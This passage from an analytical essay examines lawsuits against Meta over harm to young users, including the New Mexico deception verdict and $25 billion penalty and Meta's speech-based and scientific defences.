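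The settlement did not establish fault, because the Oakland jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone. A company that believes it is innocent may still prefer to pay. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought this unlikely, if not impossible. But even a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $20 billion, which is more than the settlement.

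The design changes are more informative than the money because they show that Meta considered these protections workable by 2026. They do not establish that Meta had refused them earlier, although the states cited evidence that its existing time-limit tools had done more for its public image than for teenagers. Meta also urged its rivals to adopt similar measures, which it has a commercial interest in, since teenagers who reach a daily cap on Instagram can open another app.

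All these cases concern harm to young users. They settle nothing about whether Facebook polarised adults or led them to believe false claims.

A separate New Mexico case came closer to those subjects. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that on 25 September a jury found Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer law, Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set it at $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. It grows by 15 per cent a year until Meta pays.

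The jurors in that case ruled on what Meta had told its users about misinformation and hate speech, not on how much damage either had done. Their verdict fits the law on puffery, since a company can be liable for a false account of how it handles hate speech even if its general mission is too vague to be false. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts think Meta has a good chance of reducing the penalty on appeal. Meta criticised the state's approach and expects to win, according to *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (The Dispute Index, 2026).

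### How Meta defended itself

In the New Mexico child-safety trial, Mosseri told jurors about social media's power to connect people. At the start of his testimony in Oakland, he defended Meta's record and its progress on child safety and privacy. In its written defence before the Oakland trial, Meta gave seven reasons why the states' deception claims should fail, and none was that it had a good purpose. Meta argued, for example, that its services were not addictive, that many of its statements were not made in the course of business, and that 62 of them were puffery or aspiration.

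The states brought the mission into the case. The statements they challenged as deceptive included Zuckerberg's 2021 testimony to Congress that Meta's services "help people stay connected to people they care about". He had called this one of the most fundamental and important human things the company does. They also challenged his claim that, according to the research Meta had seen, using social apps to connect with others can make people feel less lonely.

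Meta replied that both statements were opinions on a matter of public concern, which the First Amendment protects. Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for Meta on this point in *People of the State of California, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). She thought it equally plausible that Zuckerberg's words were meant to reassure worried consumers and improve the brand's image. That would make them commercial speech, which the Constitution does not protect if it is misleading. She left the question for trial, but the settlement came before the trial.

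It would have been hard to prove the first statement false, since Facebook and Messenger do help some people stay in touch. The second would have been easier to challenge, because a jury could have compared it with the research Meta had seen. Zuckerberg told Congress that connecting people was a reason to value the company's services, but in court Meta's lawyers defended his words as opinion.

Meta also argued that the states could not rely on its executives' answers to Congress, because the law protects what people say when they petition the government. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this too, because there was evidence that Meta had repeated such statements in its public messaging. Executives who appeal to the mission at a hearing therefore cannot assume that the law protects what they say.

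### Objections about speech and science

Meta and other critics of these cases object that punishing a platform for its design punishes speech. An endless feed is a way of presenting what people have written and filmed, and few teenagers would keep scrolling if the content didn't interest them. If the harm depends on the content, liability for the design may push companies to remove lawful posts. In a case against TikTok, a federal appeals court held that a recommendation algorithm is the platform's own expression. By that reasoning, a platform loses its Section 230 immunity for what it recommends but can claim First Amendment protection.

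Judges have separated a platform's features from its content, since a notification at two in the morning can wake a child whatever the message is about. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not block claims about endless scrolling, frequent notifications and posts that soon disappear, News From The States reported. A California judge said in 2023 that Meta could have warned users about such features without deleting any posts. Gonzalez Rogers was more cautious, limiting the states' claims of unfair design to filters that alter people's appearance, tools for restricting time, and Instagram's multiple accounts. She also expressed scepticism about the broader claims that Meta had failed to warn users.

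The Massachusetts court did not address Meta's First Amendment argument, so the company can raise it again, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Massachusetts AG's Addiction Suit*. Parts of the August settlement also concern content directly. Limits on material about eating disorders may protect some teenagers, but they could also hide people's posts about their recovery. A ban on notifications during school hours raises much less of a free speech problem.

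The other main objection is that the science is unsettled. Meta pointed out that neither of the two standard manuals of mental disorders lists social media addiction, and argued that its executives could not have lied about a condition that doctors do not recognise. Gonzalez Rogers replied that one of the manuals dates from 2013 and that the executives had denied addictiveness in general terms, without mentioning any diagnosis. A jury could reasonably take "addictive" to mean that teenagers use the services compulsively and to their own detriment. The evidence included a 2023 company presentation of a survey in which 56 per cent of teenage Instagram users found it difficult to manage their time on social media. This suggests that the problem is common but does not show what causes it.

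This reply is more convincing for claims of deception than for claims of injury, because a company can mislead people about its own research even while scientists disagree about the size of the harm. The woman in Los Angeles had to show that the services had harmed her in particular, which the small average effects in the deactivation experiments neither rule out nor establish. One jury's conclusion about one woman is also poor evidence about teenagers in general. An appeals court could reject the Los Angeles jury's finding about what caused her illness without casting doubt on the New Mexico jury's finding that Meta misled the public.
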